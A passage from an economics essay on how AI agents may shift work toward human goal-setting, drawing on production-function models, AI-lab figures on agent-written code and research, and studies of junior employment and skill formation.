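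However, a job can be messy or open-ended without being both. A client who writes a brief for a freelancer has separated the goal from the work. If people can usually do that, objective-setting is only weakly bundled with the rest of the job, and a few people can write briefs for a great many agents. If they discover what they want only by doing some of the work, as Hullman argues firms do with strategy, the bundle is strong and people have to stay involved throughout. The number of jobs that survive depends a great deal on which case is more common.

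### How many goal-setters an economy needs

In the 100-hour project, people spend 20 hours on open-ended work. Suppose AI does the other 80 hours of work at almost no cost, and the price falls in proportion to the human hours, to a fifth of what it was. Imas explains that the effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2, and firms need about 45 hours of human work for every 100 they needed before. If it is 1.5, sales rise about elevenfold and firms need about 224 hours.

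Even in the worse case, demand for open-ended work more than doubles, from 20 hours to 45. But the people who did the other 80 hours now want some of it. If they can't do it well, those who already could will earn more. If most of them can, workers offering up to 100 hours of labour compete for 45 hours of work, and pay falls. Garicano and his co-authors find the same effect in a working paper that Owens describes. Productivity rises most when firms break jobs apart, but the displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks and lower the pay for those tasks.

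Open-ended work may also come to take less time. If agents need only two hours of direction per project, the price of a project falls to a fiftieth of its original level. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, firms then need 14 hours of human work, which is less than the 20 hours of open-ended work they bought at the start, so demand falls even for the people who set the goals. Mollick planned to spend 20 minutes a month directing Fable as it ran a business. At that rate, one person working 160 hours a month could oversee 480 businesses, although his decision to halt the trial suggests that 20 minutes was too little.

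People who keep such jobs could become very well paid. Someone who chooses goals 5% better than the next candidate adds $5,000 when directing one $100,000 project and $100,000 when directing 20 of them. Employers would compete hard for the best person and have little use for the twentieth best. Judgement would be as valuable as the economists expect, but most people who have some of it would earn nothing from it.

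Travel agents went through something like this before AI. According to Silicon Continent, online booking helped to cut their number by more than 60% from its peak around 2000, while those who remained moved into planning luxury trips. Their average earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%. Together, these changes mean that the occupation's total earnings fell by more than half relative to the average wage. A reader of Silicon Continent pointed out that average pay could have risen without anyone getting a raise, if the lowest-paid agents left.

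The best reply to the worry about crowding is to look beyond a single occupation. When AI makes many things cheaper at once, people have money left over to spend on other things. In the production function with σ at 0.5, if everyone who did specified work moves to open-ended work, five times as many people do open-ended work. Their pay is still about 17 times the original level for that work, compared with 23 times if nobody moves. This relies on newcomers being as good as those already there and on people wanting the extra output.

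Some of the spending may go to work that customers want a person to do, such as teaching, care and live performance. Imas expects many lasting jobs there. Garicano thinks more will be in managing organisations.

Another reply is that good judgement could become scarcer. Junior staff have traditionally learned it by doing routine work for senior people, and Owens reports Garicano's view that they trade this work for their training. If firms give the work to AI and hire fewer beginners, fewer people will have good judgement in 20 years, and those who do could charge more for it. That premium would come from a failure to train people, which would be bad for anyone starting a career.

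### When the bottleneck moves

The analysis so far assumes a fixed boundary between human and machine work. If machines take over more tasks, pay can rise for a long time and then collapse. The table uses the same production function, with σ at 0.5 and machines 100 times as productive as at the start. It assumes that the people who began with 20% of the tasks all keep working and move to the tasks machines still can't do.

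| Share of tasks left to people | Output | Human share of income | Pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 times | 96% | 23 times |
| 5% | 45 times | 57% | 129 times |
| 1% | 96 times | 5% | 23 times |
| None | 100 times | 0% | Nothing |

These people earn much more after losing three quarters of their tasks, because they can put four times as much effort into each one that remains. As machines take most of the remaining tasks, extra human effort on the last few adds less and less, and the income goes to whoever owns the machines. A low elasticity of substitution therefore doesn't guarantee people a large share of income. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a similar result in a model where machines improve by gathering data. Tasks where productivity grows slowly tend to absorb a growing share of spending, which economists call the Baumol effect. In the paper's model, the spread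 of automation outweighs this effect, and the owners of capital receive a growing share of income.

High pay also gives firms a reason to remove the bottleneck. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate a task. One would still have to pay its worker to do 19 other tasks, while the other would be automating its worker's last task and would save the whole wage. A reader concluded that people in such jobs would become "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Open-ended work would be the last task once machines did everything else, so firms would invest most in automating it just when that work paid best. That investment would fail if the limit were permanent, but few people argue that it is.

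Work other than judgement could also turn out to be the scarcest. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Only one of their examples, negotiating a delicate business deal, looks much like office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) likewise treats physical tasks as the lasting bottleneck. If so, an electrician might gain more than a strategist. Land and natural resources can also be bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI won't create more of them, and if they are scarcest, the income goes to their owners.

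Writers disagree about how soon any of this will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts annual economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly on the view that automation will arrive earlier than they assume. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

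Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. If machines never master about 3% of tasks, workers eventually receive all the income, and growth slows to the rate at which people improve. If machines master everything, the owners of capital receive all the income and growth explodes. If the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, capital's share of income stays at a little over a third. When automation continues at its historical pace, growth follows almost the same path in all three futures for the next 75 years. Growth figures from the next few decades could therefore look nearly the same whether workers eventually receive all of the income or none of it.

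## What companies and labour markets show so far

If AI carries out work well but sets objectives and judges results poorly, employers would probably have it carry out tasks before they let it decide what to do or whether the results are good. Demand should then hold up better for people who set goals than for people who carry them out. Junior staff usually set fewer goals, so demand for their work should fall first.

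Even if AI were equally good at execution and setting direction, employers would probably delegate execution first, because it is usually easier to check and owners like to keep control of the direction.

### Who directs the work at AI companies

Staff at AI companies have the newest models, know how to use them and write a great deal of software, much of which can be tested automatically. If agents aren't setting the direction of work there, they probably aren't doing so in many other places.

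Three of these companies have released figures on how much of their work agents do. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its number from Anthropic's October securities filing, and Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research. Huxiu reports Google DeepMind's internal statistics, and OpenAI's figure comes from *Research acceleration* (2026).

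| Company | Measure | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led | 26%, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that AI completed | 91.3% | September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Proposed code changes that needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction | 11.9% | September 2026 |
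| OpenAI | Agent workdays for each human workday in research | 3.1 | Mid-August 2026 |

Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code but leads only about a quarter of its research and development, and it did even that quarter under human supervision. A scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) helps explain the difference. It rates, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each of more than 60 AI research tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. At level three, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level four, it "leads", which means that it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. AI can therefore lead a task that it had no part in choosing. It works with little or no human involvement only at level five.

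Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective. People disagree about how well AI does tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, so Epoch AI tried to split those tasks especially finely. Counting how many of the 60 tasks AI leads could still be misleading, because the few it doesn't lead might be the ones that limit progress.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26% figure, and models tend to favour their own work. A steady bias could inflate the figure, but it would not by itself produce such a large rise in six months.

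The Google DeepMind figures suggest that people steered or contributed to about 88% of the proposed changes, but that share includes any change that took three or more rounds of instruction. A change would count if a developer asked three times for clearer variable names, as it would if a developer redesigned the core of a program. The figure shows that people were involved, but not how much of their contribution was judgement. The remaining 12% could also have begun with a person's request.

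Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that people remained involved even as some components became automated. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so the lab could be making more use of AI while people still choose the direction.

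OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. OpenAI doesn't expect this division of work to last, as it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

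OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while carrying out the next project may take thousands of lines of code. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's figures on interventions are more useful. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, but a substantial minority needed none.

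The best outside evidence on who sets the direction of research is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As Kanke notes, METR found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas. But the report predates most of the rise in Anthropic's figure, and it assessed the risk that agents would escape control, not their research taste.

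METR returned to Anthropic in the autumn and used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help was a large part of the reason. Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Both estimates can be right, because a comparison with the previous year also includes the effect of more computing power.

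METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check METR's reasoning for themselves. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, so faster progress on them doesn't show that Claude is getting better at choosing research directions.

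Anthropic argues that progress could keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good research taste. Its June essay *When AI builds itself* describes direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction of work", as quoted on the link blog skybrian. If the fraction were 5% and agents did everything else, each researcher could direct up to 20 times as much work as before. Whether Anthropic would then want more or fewer researchers depends partly on how much computing power it has for experiments.

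### How other people divide the work

Users outside the AI companies also do most of the planning themselves. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject.

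Some academic scientists have delegated part of the objective-setting to ChatGPT while continuing to do much of the research themselves. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When the scientists were still exploring, they often asked it to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

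This arrangement may be sensible, because a scientist can read ten suggestions in a few minutes and ignore nine. A bad suggestion therefore does little harm, while a bad analysis can spoil a paper. On this view, people hand over whatever is easy to check, including some of the work of thinking up goals. All three researchers work for OpenAI, and scientists who sign up for a ChatGPT plan probably like using it more than their colleagues do.

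Three independent research groups examined about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). But a consequential task can still be specified in advance. Filling in a tax return has serious consequences, for example, but the tax authority has already decided what a correct return looks like.

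Records like these show who made a decision, but not why it was left to them. A programmer may do the planning themselves because Claude does it badly, because a manager insists, or because planning is the part of the job they enjoy.

### Employment and pay

A job can survive even when AI becomes good at its best-known task. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) describes how, ten years earlier, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton urged people to stop training radiologists, predicting that deep learning would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. Yet radiologists remain in short supply, and some hospitals and imaging centres have backlogs of more than a month.

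Radiologists also check scans against patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and sign the reports, so the shortage of radiologists fits the prediction that judgement will hold its value. But the shortage could have other explanations. An ageing population needs more scans, and rules about who may sign a report would protect radiologists' jobs even if software had better judgement.

Payroll records give a more direct test of whether junior work shrinks first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment in each group after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations, such as software development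 and customer service, relative to the least exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

The losses were concentrated where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, rather than to learn or to improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from experience. But pay had hardly changed, so their data show no sign yet of a growing premium for experienced workers.

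Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a similar pattern in résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into the business. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mostly because adopters hired fewer beginners, while their senior employment kept growing. This comparison is less reliable than one within a single firm, because companies that adopt AI early may have been planning to reorganise anyway.

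*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI had little or no average effect on pay or hours in Denmark, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either. The study linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. The data end in 2024, and an average across all workers could hide job losses among beginners. Danish employers may also react differently from American ones.

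Age is a rough proxy for whether someone sets goals at work, which is what the five-step argument is about. Some 24-year-olds set goals for a small company, and plenty of 50-year-olds carry out other people's plans. Older workers might also keep their jobs because dismissing them is expensive, or because they know the customers. If employers find it easier to stop hiring than to fire people, young workers will suffer first regardless of what AI is good at.

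Rising interest rates could explain some of the American results. The Federal Reserve raised rates from near zero to over 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, and ChatGPT was released during that period. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out technology firms, and a fall in a firm's total hiring would not produce the pattern they found within firms. But a firm that needs to save money might well stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring junior nurses, even without AI.

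Slow adoption is a reason to expect small effects so far. *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) cites surveys showing that 25% of US firms use AI to produce goods or services. About 40% of working-age Americans use generative AI for work, but only about 5% of working hours involve it. If people became twice as productive in those hours and nothing else changed, total output would rise by about 5%. Spread over several years, that increase would be hard to separate from an ordinary economic cycle. Because AI use is still so low, today's employment figures are also a poor guide to what will happen if employers start to use agents as much as OpenAI's researchers do.

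AI can also change what a job involves without eliminating the job. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated what would remain of various occupations without the tasks that people already give to Claude. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and spend more time negotiating contracts and dealing with owners and tenants, as the five-step argument predicts. Travel agents would lose complex planning and be left with selling tickets and collecting payments.

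This is a calculation, not a record of actual events. Still, the travel agents are a difficult case for people who expect the open-ended part of a job to survive, because work may be easy to delegate even if it takes skill and experience. The agents who remained after online booking spread had moved into planning luxury trips, but Claude can do much of that planning because the client has usually supplied the goal and can compare two itineraries in minutes.

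### Learning judgement by doing routine work

If beginners learn judgement by doing routine work for senior people, as Garicano believes, giving that work to AI could eventually leave a profession short of people with judgement. Economics research is a good example. Goldsmith-Pinkham, an economist at Yale, gave a lecture at Emory University in November on whether AI will replace research assistants. It divided knowledge work into production, verification and judgement, which means asking whether the output was what we wanted. AI has rapidly cut the cost of producing code, analysis and proofs. Goldsmith-Pinkham is an optimist, but says that anyone who expects AI to replace assistants should also ask whether it will replace graduate students and professors.

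In a study of whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, production means combining the employment records and running the statistics. Verification means checking, for instance, that the program hasn't dropped every restaurant that closed during the study. Judgement means deciding whether the comparison answers the question, since a state that raises its minimum wage may already have had a stronger economy. A research assistant traditionally does most of the production and some of the verification, and sees how the professor handles the rest. An assistant who has found the missing restaurants is more likely to look for gaps in the next set of records.

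AI changes the cost of this arrangement. Suppose a professor pays an assistant $60,000 a year for work worth $55,000, and accepts the $5,000 loss as the price of training a future colleague. If an agent can do the same work for $5,000, hiring the assistant costs $55,000 more than using the agent. The profession may still need new economists, but an individual professor has much less reason to pay to train one, especially if the assistant will leave for another university.

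Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can get in the way of learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need when they supervise an agent. But developers who used the AI to ask about concepts did much better than those who let it write everything.

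Experienced people may lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so some of the fall could come from differences between the two groups. Spotting a growth is also closer to perception than to deciding what is worth doing.

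Other evidence suggests that people can learn from AI. In the call-centre study in which novices became 34% more productive, staff who had used the AI still worked faster than before when the software failed, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. Conlon and Schwardmann's game designers also made more creative games after watching the AI. A research assistant who directs an agent can try ten research designs in the time it once took to program one. If judgement comes from seeing how decisions turn out, that assistant could develop it faster than earlier assistants did.

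Anthropic's coding sessions suggest that people don't always have to do a task themselves to judge it well. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, and knowledge of their own field helped them get more from Claude. An accountant can evidently direct Claude to build an accounting program without having spent years as a programmer. But the accountant still had to learn accounting, and most people in those sessions presumably learned their professions before AI could do much of the work.

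Beginners may also lose some of their contact with experienced colleagues. Several OpenAI teams have held sessions where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year as agents have become good at finding the faults, and one team has stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Using agents saves everyone time and may give the researchers better answers. But a senior colleague might also mention that an experiment wasn't worth running, which an agent that fixes it won't necessarily do.
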